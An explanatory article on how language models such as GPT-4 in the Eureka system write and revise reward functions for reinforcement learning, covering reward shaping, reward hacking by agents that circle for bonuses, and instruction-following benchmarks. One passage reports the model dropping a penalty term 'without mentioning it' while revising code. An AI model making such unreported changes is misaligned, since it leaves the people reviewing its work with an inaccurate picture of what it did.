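# How language models design reward functions: instruction following, code generation and self-reflection

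## Reward functions and why they are hard to write

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. It is usually written as a short piece of code, and even specialists find writing it slow and error-prone. Since 2023 researchers have been using large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write reward functions. The model takes a description of the task, writes a reward function, and often revises it based on the training results.

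### Agents, policies and rewards

A small standard task illustrates most of the basic terms. MiniGrid is a collection of simple grid worlds for testing learning algorithms. In one of them, described on Farama's documentation page *Door Key*, the learning program, called the agent, must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green goal square. The state is the situation at a given step, including where the agent stands, whether it holds the key and whether the door is locked. An action is what the agent does next, such as turning, moving forward, picking something up or opening something. An episode is one attempt, from the start until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time.

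A policy is what an agent has learned to do in each situation. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network that takes the agent's observations and outputs a probability for each action. Training begins with a policy that acts more or less at random, runs it for many episodes, and raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than usual.

"More reward" here means a larger sum of all the rewards that follow, which researchers call the return. They often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, late rewards count as much as early ones. Because the algorithm maximises this sum, a reward that looks harmless in a single step can dominate the total once an agent has collected it several hundred times.

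The key-and-door task has a sparse reward, meaning the agent is rewarded only when it succeeds. An agent that reaches the goal receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so a quick success scores nearly 1, and a failed episode scores 0. Picking up the key and opening the door bring no reward. Until a randomly acting agent happens to do everything in the right order, all its actions receive zero, so there is no difference in reward to learn from. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on this task for 3,000 episodes with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning algorithm). The agents ended up succeeding 99.8% of the time on a five-by-five grid, but only 2.3% of the time on an eight-by-eight grid, where random actions are much less likely to reach the goal.

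The usual remedy is a dense reward, which also gives reward for partial progress. Adding such bonuses to a task with a sparse reward is called reward shaping, and each term in the resulting function, such as a bonus for picking up the key, is a reward component. When a person wrote and tuned the bonuses, the same algorithm solved the eight-by-eight grid every time.

### A bonus that pays for wandering

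Shaping can also go badly wrong. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.02 for every forward step, because the agent has to move to get anywhere. Fifty steps then earn about as much as reaching a goal worth about 1, even though each bonus looks negligible.

According to *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022), the eight-by-eight grid allows 640 steps per episode, and a direct route to the goal takes 18 steps and earns 0.9747. At least two of those steps are needed to pick up the key and open the door, so the 0.02 bonus for moving forward adds at most 16 × 0.02 = 0.32, for a total just under 1.3. An agent that ignores the goal and moves forward for the whole episode earns up to 640 × 0.02 = 12.8, about ten times as much. To reach that maximum, it would have to choose "forward" at every step, which it can do by pushing against a wall if the code checks only the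 action and not the movement. Walking in a tight square, with a turn after each step, earns half as much, 6.4, which is still about five times the total for the direct route.

The agent also has an incentive to delay at each step. Reaching the goal one step later lowers the final reward by 0.9 ÷ 640, or about 0.0014, while a forward step earns 0.02, about fourteen times as much. Discounting reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. With γ = 0.99, the value Wang and colleagues used, an endless run of forward steps is worth 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2, against roughly 1.1 for going straight to the goal. The designer could shrink the bonus, but delay only lowers the total reward once the bonus falls below 0.0014 per step. At that size, the whole direct route earns about 0.02 in bonuses, which gives the agent almost no guidance.

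Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns high reward in a way that does not achieve what the designer wanted. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent trained with a bonus written by a language model learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time, even though the learning algorithm worked correctly.

### Shaping that cannot pay for circling

There is a way of shaping that closes this loophole by construction. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed that the designer first give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is then

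γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Take γ = 1 and follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The shaping rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and only the first and last remain. If the agent returns to where it started, sₙ and s₀ are the same state and the total is zero, no matter how many steps it took. The forward-step bonus adds up to a positive amount over a closed loop, so no choice of Φ can reproduce it.

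For the key-and-door task, a designer might set the potential to 0 at the start, 0.3 once the agent holds the key and 0.6 once the door is open. The agent then receives 0.3 for picking up the key and another 0.3 for opening the door. It loses 0.3 if it closes the door again, so it gains nothing by repeatedly opening and closing it. A plain bonus of 0.3 for each opening would reward the agent every time it reopened the door.

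When γ is below 1, the same cancellation leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the designer also sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode, every episode from a given start receives the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. This constant cannot change which behaviour is best, so a policy that is optimal with the shaping is also optimal without it. Ng and colleagues, who are known for this result, also traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack this form, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

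The guarantee covers only the best possible policy, not whether training will find it or how soon. A badly chosen Φ gives the agent no useful guidance, and choosing a good one takes the same knowledge of the task as writing any other bonus. In practice, most shaping uses ad hoc bonuses without this guarantee, and language models mostly write these too. A common compromise is to give each bonus only once per episode. This stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but Wang and colleagues point out that the bonus can still change which route the agent prefers.

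### How experts go about it

Practitioners mostly design reward functions by guessing, training with the guess, looking at the result and guessing again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports from the same survey that 89% considered the rewards they had designed suboptimal. The sample is small, and the experts were reporting on their own work.

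Booth and colleagues also watched people write reward functions. They gave 30 participants with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent has to avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. A reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

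Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a function whose optimal policy failed the task in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for the reverse and −1.0 for being both. The best policy under this function is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the values seem a reasonable ranking of the situations. Each step at the water earns 0.3, and the agent could become thirsty and lose that reward if it walked to the food. This repeats the forward-step mistake of giving a small positive reward for something the agent can do forever. Booth and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that participants were mostly grading how good each situation was in itself (83% said something of the kind), while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

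97% of participants added shaping, although every algorithm available to them could have learned from the sparse reward alone. The study used one toy world and a one-hour session, so it is limited evidence about professional practice. But errors seem unlikely to become rarer when a reward function has a dozen interacting components instead of four numbers.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave a precise statement of what all this trial and error is looking for. In the slightly adapted form that Ma and colleagues use for language models, the task is to find

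R* = arg max F(A(R)), taken over all available reward functions R

The symbols are best read from the inside out. R is a candidate, one reward function waiting for a test. A is the learning algorithm together with its settings and the environment in which it runs, and A(R) is the policy that comes out when A trains an agent on R. F is the trusted measure of task performance: it takes a policy and returns a single number, the fitness score. "Arg max" means the choice of R that makes this number as large as possible, and R* is the name for that choice. In the key-and-door task, R would be a short Python function, A would be 3,000 episodes of PPO on the eight-by-eight grid, and F would be the share of episodes in which the trained agent reaches the goal. (In the original version F scores the agent's whole lifetime of behaviour, learning included, averaged over a range of environments.)

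Training directly on the fitness score F is allowed, since F, written as a reward, is one of the options for R. The best R can therefore never do worse than F, and Singh and colleagues showed that it can do better. They built a grid world with two boxes that could contain food, defined fitness as the amount of food an agent ate in its lifetime, and tested 54,000 reward functions by brute force. In one condition, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function in that condition gave a hungry agent a slightly higher reward if it had just opened a box, although opening boxes contributes nothing to fitness. Agents that trained on it spent the first half of their lives learning to reach and open the boxes, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

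Scoring reward functions takes a lot of computation because nobody can compute F from the text of R, so each candidate needs a training run. The score alone does not show which component was at fault.

The same reward function can succeed with one learning algorithm and fail with another, so a designer who tunes it by trial and error is tuning it to one particular algorithm. To measure this effect, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions in the hunger-and-thirst world, once with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8, and ranked the functions by task performance each time. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. So it makes little sense to call a reward function good without naming the algorithm that will learn from it, and even an expert's close reading of the code cannot fully replace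 a training run.

Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo (2026) start from the same equation in *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks*, where the task is to route data between satellites. They also say that designing a reward function by hand takes expert knowledge and repeated experiments.

### Where a language model comes in

Singh and colleagues could search by brute force because each of their reward functions was a short table of numbers. When reward functions are programs, there are too many to try, so researchers use a language model to propose sensible candidates.

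A large language model is a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) explains that this lets the model predict how likely a sequence of words is in context. Given a prompt, which is the text a user supplies, the model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. After this training alone, it tends to continue the prompt, so a request for a reward function might produce more requests. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of instructions paired with good responses, which makes it much more likely to do what the user asks.

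Reward design draws on three abilities, each at a different point in the work:

- Instruction following means doing what the prompt asks within the limits it sets. It matters when the model reads the task: what counts as success, which variables the code may use, what the designer has ruled out.
- Code generation means producing a program that runs and computes the intended number. Running is the easier half. In MiniGrid, action 2 is "move forward" and action 0 is "turn left", and a program that mixes them up will run without any error while it pays the agent for spinning on the spot.
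- Self-reflection is a model's criticism of its own output, meant to guide a revision. It comes in after training, when there are results to look at. If the agent's return is high and it hardly ever reaches the goal, a useful criticism would single out the forward-step bonus, and the revision would remove it.

Eureka, a system that uses all three abilities, repeats this loop several times for each task. A weakness in any of these abilities can produce the same low fitness score, so it is hard to tell from a finished run whether the model misread the task, wrote the wrong code or drew the wrong lesson from the results.

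## Eureka, a system that uses all three abilities

Eureka is a program that searches for reward functions. It asks a language model for a batch of candidates, trains a policy on each one, and gives the model a record of how the best candidate did so it can write a better batch. Ma and colleagues, of NVIDIA and three American universities, released it in October 2023 and used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from the same year, to write the code. Language models have improved much since then, but researchers still compare new methods with Eureka. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), for example, uses a small version of the same loop, run with GPT-6 Astra, as a baseline.

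### The loop step by step

A user of Eureka supplies a description of the task, the source code of the environment and a fitness function F. The description can be as short as one line, such as "To make the ant run forward as fast as possible" for a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. A script trims the source code to the part that computes the agent's observations. This part shows the model the available variables, such as positions, speeds and joint angles, but leaves out any existing reward code. The model later receives scores from F, but never the code of F.

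One run of the search then goes like this:

1. Send the model the description, the trimmed code and some general instructions, and ask for a reward function. Repeat the same request until there are 16 candidates. This step draws on instruction following and code generation.
2. Train a policy on each candidate that runs. The language model has no part in this.
3. Score each policy with F and pick the candidate with the highest score. If it beats every earlier winner, store it as the best so far. This needs no language model either.
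4. Run a script that turns the winner's training record into text. Again, no language model.
5. Send the model the winner's code and this text, and ask it to analyse the record and write a better reward function. Collect 16 independent replies. This step needs all three abilities: self-reflection to find the fault, code generation to fix it, and instruction following to keep to the required format.
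6. Return to step 2 with the new batch. After five batches, output the stored candidate.

Each run has five rounds, one of first attempts and four of revisions, and produces 80 candidates. Ma and colleagues did five runs for each task, for a total of 400 candidates. Each run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

Asking 16 times also protects the search against code that crashes. If half of all programs failed to run, and the failures were independent, all 16 would fail about once in 65,000 batches. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, the first batch contained at least one program that ran.

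Each revision prompt includes only the best reward function from the latest batch and its record, leaving out the other 15 and everything from earlier rounds. The next batch builds on that reward function even if an earlier round produced a better one. Results can therefore get worse from one round to the next, although Eureka stores the best reward function found so far. Several later methods, including REvolve and RF-Agent, keep more candidates available for revision. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) compares these two methods with Eureka.

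### What the script records and what the model adds

The first prompt tells the model that it is a reward engineer and gives rules for the code that apply to any task. The code may use only variables that already exist in the environment. It must return the total reward and, separately, the value of each component. If the code applies an exponential function to a component, it must also include a named "temperature" parameter that sets how steeply the reward responds.

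The next step depends on the separate component values. Ma and colleagues call it reward reflection, although a script does it rather than the model. The script logs each component and the task score at regular points during training, ten of them in the published examples. It adds the maximum, mean and minimum of each, does the same for episode length, and pastes the numbers into a fixed template. Self-reflection begins only when the model reads this record, interprets it and edits the reward function.

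Even the interpretation comes with help. Below the numbers, the template gives three rules:

- If the success rate stays near zero, rewrite the whole reward function.
- If a component hardly changes during training, the learning algorithm cannot optimise it as written, so change its scale, rewrite it or drop it.
- If one component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

An experienced practitioner would use rules like these. The people who wrote the prompt therefore supply part of the diagnosis, and the model has to pick the rule that fits the record and write new code based on it.

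### One revision, followed through

In one published example, the goal is to make the humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, run as fast as possible. The winning candidate in the second round had one component for forward speed v and another for torso height h, which was meant to keep the robot upright. The model then revised both components and added a third for the effort in the robot's actions a.

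| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | exp(v) | exp(v ÷ 5) |
| Torso height | exp(h) | exp(h ÷ 10) |
| Effort | none | −exp(size of a ÷ 5) |

In the training record, the speed component rose from 1.05 to 204, while the height component stayed between 3.02 and 3.33. So the second rule applied to height and the third to speed. In its reply, the model identified the flat height component and wrote that it would balance the two components better.

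The new formulas improve the balance. A state that used to earn 204 for speed now earns 204 to the power of one fifth, about 2.9, while the typical reward for height falls from 3.27 to about 1.13. Speed outweighed height by roughly 60 to 1 before the edit and by less than 3 to 1 after it. But the height component became even flatter. Over the range of heights in the record, it now varies by about 0.01, down from 0.31. The model raised the temperature, which makes this formula less steep, so the change was in the wrong direction if the aim was to make height matter more by itself. The effort penalty has no basis in the record, since the script had logged nothing about effort. The model presumably added it because such penalties are common in robotics.

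The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Three things changed at once, so this result doesn't show which of them helped. Eureka also trains only one policy per candidate during the search, so picking the best of 16 candidates favours those that had a lucky run.

In a second example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, and the score counts how many targets it reaches in a row. The first winning reward function had a single component, for closeness to the target orientation. The model rated this component adequate and added a penalty "for large angular velocities" (fast spinning). The code applies the penalty above a spin speed ω of 5 and computes it as exp(−10 × (ω − 5)). The penalty therefore shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.90 at a speed of 5.01 to 0.007 at 5.5. The program ran without an error but did nearly the opposite of what the model had described. The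 score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, and the candidate won its round. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the model interpreted the record correctly or that its code does what it intended.

The model also broke a formatting rule in the first round of this example. It created a temperature variable, as the prompt required, but wrote the number 20 directly into the formula instead of using the variable. This did no harm here, but changing the variable later would have had no effect.

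### The test on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot in Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that runs many copies of a robot in parallel on a graphics processor. Nine tasks come with the simulator and range from balancing a pole on a cart to flying a quadcopter. The other 20 come from a benchmark called Bidexterous Manipulation, or Dexterity, in which two robot hands do things like open a bottle, stack blocks or throw an object from one hand to the other. F is a quantity such as distance covered or time balanced for the first nine tasks, and essentially success or failure for the Dexterity tasks.

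The task descriptions came from the benchmarks' documentation wherever possible, including any mistakes. For example, the description of the DoorCloseInward task describes "a closed door to be opened", but under F the task succeeds when the two door handles are close together, which presumably means the door is shut. A model that followed the description literally would write a reward for the wrong behaviour. The search could still recover, because it selects rewards by their F scores.

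The main baseline was the set of reward functions that the benchmarks' creators had written by hand. Two other baselines were policies trained directly on F and Language to Rewards, an earlier system in which a language model fills in templates and calls ready-made reward components. Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as the pole on the cart, but far worse on complex ones. Even Eureka's first batch, with the same number of candidates, did better than Language to Rewards.

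For the final test, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each method's chosen reward function, took the highest task score from ten checkpoints of each training run, and averaged the five scores. This removes much of the effect of luck in the search, because a reward function chosen after one lucky run has to score well again in new runs. All methods used the same PPO settings, which should favour the human-written reward functions because the benchmarks' creators had tuned the settings for them.

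The comparison favours Eureka in another respect. Its entry is the best result of five searches, which selected candidates using the same F that decides the final score. The human reward functions went into the test unchanged. The people who wrote them probably tried several versions too (the code for one still contains disabled lines from earlier attempts), but there is no record of how many or what they were optimising for. The experiment compares a heavy automated search with finished human work, so it provides little evidence of what an expert could do with 400 training runs.

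### What the 83% and the 52% mean

Distances, times and success counts have different units, so Ma and colleagues put them on a common scale, the human-normalised score:

(Method − Sparse) ÷ |Human − Sparse|

Method is the task score of policies trained on Eureka's reward function, Human is the score with the human-written one, and Sparse is the score after training directly on F. The vertical bars give the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. If training on F gives a task score of 2, the human reward function gives 6 and Eureka's gives 8, the human-normalised score is (8 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2) = 1.5. A score of 1 means that Eureka's reward function does as well as the human one, and 0 means that it does only as well as training directly on F.

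The scale becomes unstable when the human reward function is hardly better than F, because calculating the score then means dividing by a number close to zero. On a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, one Eureka reward function scored 11.98. To stop such cases from dominating the average, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3. With these limits, the average over the 29 tasks was 52% above the human level. The upper limit lowers this average, but the lower limit raises it, because a task on which Eureka did worse than F counts as 0 instead of a negative number.

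The abstract also states that Eureka "outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks". The results section claims only that Eureka matches or exceeds the human level on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the abstract counts ties as wins. The outright wins can't be counted exactly because the task-by-task Dexterity results appear only in a bar chart without numbers. It would be accurate to say that Eureka did at least as well as the human reward functions on 83% of the tasks, which would still have been a striking result in 2023.

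GPT-4 does not seem to have simply remembered the human reward functions. Both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when its training data ended. Ma and colleagues also computed the GPT-4 and human rewards for the same moments of training on the Isaac Gym tasks and measured how strongly they were correlated. Wholesale copying would have produced high correlations, but most were weak, and they tended to be weaker on the harder tasks. One reward function for the robot hand had a correlation of −0.26 with the human one and a human-normalised score of 1.45.

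Another small test, outside Isaac Gym, used the humanoid in MuJoCo, a different physics simulator, where the observations are a list of 376 numbers with a table explaining each one. The humanoid ran at a speed of 7.68 with Eureka's reward function, compared with 5.92 with the official one.

### Removing parts of the system

Ma and colleagues ran three relevant ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much that part contributes.

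The first test removed the component values from the feedback, so the model received only the task scores recorded during training. The average human-normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest drops for robots with many joints and sensors. This result is an average over the five searches, while the other results use the best one, so it better represents a typical run. The model still received some feedback in both versions, so the 28.6% measures the effect of the component values, and the effect of feedback as a whole could be larger.

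The second tested whether revision helps. Ma and colleagues show that the best reward function found so far keeps improving over the five rounds, but a running best can only stay level or rise as candidates accumulate, even if the revisions are no better than first attempts. A more informative test compared 32 first attempts with 16 first attempts followed by 16 revisions. The version with revisions did better on both benchmarks. Ma and colleagues concluded that the evolutionary search is indispensable, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from 32 candidates when the full search uses 80. When *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) repeated the comparison with 80 candidates, a newer model and ten robot-arm tasks, a single large round did about as well as five rounds of 16.

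The third replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, a weaker and cheaper model. Scores fell, but Eureka still matched or exceeded the human reward functions on most of the Isaac Gym tasks. The exception most relevant to code generation is ANYmal, a four-legged robot for which GPT-3.5 never produced a program that ran. Feedback can't help in that case because there is no trained policy to give feedback on.

### Pen spinning

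Eureka's demonstration of a simulated robot hand repeatedly spinning a pen around its fingers drew the most attention. Ma and colleagues describe it as the first of its kind.

Training had two stages. Eureka first wrote a reward function for turning the pen to random orientations, and a policy trained with that function until it could reach them. The same policy then trained with the same reward function on a fixed sequence of orientations that together make up one spin. Each time the pen came close enough to one orientation, the environment set the next as the target. This is curriculum learning, in which an agent practises an easier task before a harder one. After the second stage, the hand spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Neither the policy from the first stage nor a policy trained on the spinning sequence from the start could complete a single cycle.

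All three policies learned from a Eureka reward function, so the difference between them comes from the curriculum, which people designed. The test shows that a Eureka reward function was good enough for a very hard task once people had divided the task into stages. It did not include a human-written reward function for comparison, so it does not test Ma and colleagues' further claim that such tasks are infeasible with manual reward engineering.

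### Starting from a human reward function

Designers often already have a reward function that works poorly. Eureka can treat it as the best candidate from the first round, train a policy on it and ask the model for revisions as usual. Ma and colleagues tried this on several Dexterity tasks, including some where the human reward function had done better than Eureka's and some where it had done worse. On all of them, the combination did better than either the human reward function alone or Eureka starting without one.

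The kettle task suggests why. One hand has to hold a kettle and the other a bucket, and the spout has to come close to the bucket. The human-written reward function penalises the distance between the fingers and the two handles, and once both hands are near their handles, it adds a component for bringing the spout to the bucket. It led to success 11% of the time. In the training record, success was near zero and the spout component rarely rose above 0.04.

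The model kept the reward function's structure and changed the numbers, although the first of the three rules called for rewriting everything. The reward for moving the spout 0.1 units closer rose from 0.2 to 1.0, while the reward for moving the right hand's fingers closer by a total of 0.1 units fell from 0.1 to about 0.03. Success rose to 91%. On another task, in which two hands throw and catch an object, one revision raised success from 33% to 64%.

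Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at naming the variables that matter but less good at combining them into a reward. The kettle example fits this, since the revised function uses exactly the same variables as the original. Booth and colleagues saw something similar in their hunger-and-thirst world, where participants ranked the situations sensibly but chose reward values that taught the agent the wrong behavior.

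### Comments from people in place of the record

Some goals, such as running in a way that looks natural, are hard to express as a fitness function. For the humanoid, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic record with comments from a person who had watched the robot. They kept the comments in everyday language so that the method would not require expertise, and they asked for only one candidate per round.

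In the published example, a person commented on how the policies moved, and the model revised the reward function in response. The first policy moved in forward squat jumps, so the person asked for running. The second alternated its legs but kept its torso very low. The model then added a penalty for a low torso and a reward for height, and the third policy hopped forward on one foot. In the next revision, the model added components to discourage hopping, but it also removed the height reward and, without mentioning it, the low-torso penalty. The person noticed that the penalty was missing and asked for it back, and the model restored it in the fifth version. The height reward stayed out because nobody asked for it.

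This is a risk of rewriting the whole program each round, since a fix from one round can disappear in the next. In the normal loop, nobody is there to notice the loss and the prompt no longer contains the older version, so only a lower score could reveal it. The code in this experiment also has a less obvious fault. It bases the penalty for having feet off the ground on the total count across all the simulated robots, so every robot gets the same penalty whatever its own feet are doing.

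Twenty students who had not worked on the project then watched two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of the humanoid from the automatic search. Fifteen preferred the one shaped by comments, although it ran at a speed of 5.58 against the other's 7.53. Random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. Because all the students judged the same pair of robots, the study gives good evidence about these two gaits but little about the method. Still, an automatic search with this F would always have chosen the policy that most students liked less, because its fitness score was higher.

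### What Eureka leaves untested

None of these experiments separates the three abilities. GPT-3.5 is worse than GPT-4 at following instructions, writing code and criticising its own work, so swapping one for the other changes all three at once. Removing the component values changes the information the model receives but does not test how well the model interprets it. A direct test of self-reflection would give the model the record of the program it is revising in one condition and another candidate's record in the other. If the revisions were equally good in both conditions, the gains would come from having a decent program to vary and 16 chances to improve it. This is a real possibility, because the score rose in the humanoid and robot-hand edits after a doubtful diagnosis or a backwards formula. Ma and colleagues also did not test the three rules in the prompt separately, so it is unclear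 how much of the diagnosis GPT-4 could have managed without them.

The results also come almost entirely from simulation and from a single learning algorithm. Ma and colleagues report one preliminary experiment in which a real robot learned to hop. They expected Eureka to work with other simulators and algorithms, since neither is named in the prompts, but they tested this only on the MuJoCo humanoid.

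Finally, every automatic run depends on F. It determines the winner of each round, and its values are part of the record that the model reads. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) also points out this dependence. F already existed for the benchmarks, but for a new task someone would have to write it before the search could start, and any mistake in it would affect the selection in every round.

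## How well language models follow instructions

In Eureka's robot-hand example, GPT-4 created the temperature variable that the prompt required but left it out of the formula. Researchers have studied lapses like this mostly outside reward design, by asking models to write short texts under explicit rules. Their results give a rough idea of how many rules a prompt can contain before a model starts to miss some.

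### How models learned to follow instructions

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback became common in 2021 and 2022. In the latter, people compare several responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which response they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted ratings. The language model is the policy, and the preference model is its reward function.

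*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) describes a more recent addition in which a program supplies the reward. If the request is for exactly three paragraphs, a few lines of code can count them and return 1 or 0. This takes little compute and is consistent, but it has the usual weakness of a hand-written reward function, since a model can learn to produce three paragraphs with no meaningful content.

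### Checks by program and checks by judge

The same kind of program can grade a model. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints (rules that the response must obey), such as limits on length, keywords or layout. It covers 25 types of constraint, and leading models now meet nearly all of its constraints. IFBench followed in 2025 with 58 new types, partly to test whether models had learned to follow constraints in general or only the types in IFEval. One of its constraints requires the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next.

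A program can't decide whether a text suits its audience or covers the history of a sport. For such constraints, researchers use another language model as a judge, usually asking it a yes-or-no question about each requirement. These judges also make mistakes. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 305 constraint-response pairs, 78 of which the annotators had marked as failures. The judge accepted 68 of those 78 when it was given the whole document, and still accepted 45 when it was given only the relevant passage, so scores that rely on this judge are probably somewhat too high.

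The choice of judge affects models' scores more than their ranking. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had three judges grade the same responses. A model's score differed by about 7 points between the most lenient and the strictest judge, but all three ranked the 14 models in nearly the same order.

### Where models stood in 2026

GPT-5.5 averages 0.96 out of 1 on most of LIFT, while the best model in ComplexIF passes fewer than half of the tasks with program-checked constraints. Much of this difference comes from the scoring. LIFT gives credit for each constraint a response meets, but ComplexIF passes a response only if it meets all of them.

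LIFT has 784 tasks, each asking for a document on a topic such as the Ice Hockey World Championships. In eight of its ten task sets, the prompt includes an outline and attaches constraints to individual sections, so that one section has to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. In the other two sets there is no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole text. Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models and collected eight responses to each task. The average scores of five of them show how much the outline matters:

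| Model | With outline | Without outline |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Adding constraints to the outlined documents hurt small models most. On short documents, GPT-5 nano's score fell from 0.71 in the set with the fewest constraints to 0.47 in the set with the most, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. GPT-5 nano also did worse on a section when other sections had more constraints, even if the section itself had the same number. Kimi K3 was almost unaffected.

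The leading models' scores fell more when prompts had no outline, although those prompts contain far fewer constraints. Even among tasks with at most ten constraints, nearly every model scored lower without an outline. Goldstein and colleagues attribute this to constraints that apply to the whole response. But their outlined prompts also list the constraints as bullet points, while the others state them in prose, so the formatting may explain some of the gap.

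ComplexIF tests whether models follow constraints that users add over the course of a conversation. For example, a user asks for a poem, adds a rule, asks for changes and adds another rule. The benchmark grades only the final response. In 1,245 tasks, a program checks one to three constraints from IFBench. Another 1,471 tasks have a longer list of requirements, with a median of six, and a judge grades most of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the program-checked tasks with 48.4%, while the average for all 14 models was 25.1%. On the other tasks, scores ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Its lead deserves some caution because it wrote those tasks, was one of the three judges, and produced the trial responses that Xu and colleagues used to discard tasks that seemed impossible.

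Scores on the program-checked tasks are low partly because the constraints are awkward. On average, models met only 37.5% of these constraints, counted individually, compared with 90.6% of the requirements in the other set. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 had to begin each sentence of a poem with the last word of the sentence before. It failed because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". Few users would mind this mistake, but a Python program would crash if a variable name were off by one word.

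Models did considerably better when they could reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5 27B's score rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, though its responses grew from about 700 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) to more than 5,000. Conversation length made no measurable difference between four and ten user turns. Models failed constraints from the first turn about as often as those from the last, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

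Neither benchmark has results for GPT-6 Astra or later models, which would probably score higher.

### What happens as constraints accumulate

A simple calculation shows why small error rates matter. Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability 0.95, and failing one has no effect on the others. It then meets all ten constraints in a prompt with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A model that follows each rule 95% of the time breaks at least one of ten rules in about 40% of its responses. To follow all ten in 95% of its responses, it would have to follow each one about 99.5% of the time.

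Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested how well this calculation describes real models. She gave 15 models prompts with between one and twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types that a program can check. A prompt might ask for an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e" and no word longer than eight letters. Averaged over all models, the share of individual constraints met in a prompt with k constraints was close to

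72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added constraint lowered the success rate for every constraint by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted a formula for this decline to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points on average. With eight constraints, models met 41% of the constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. The share of responses that met every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

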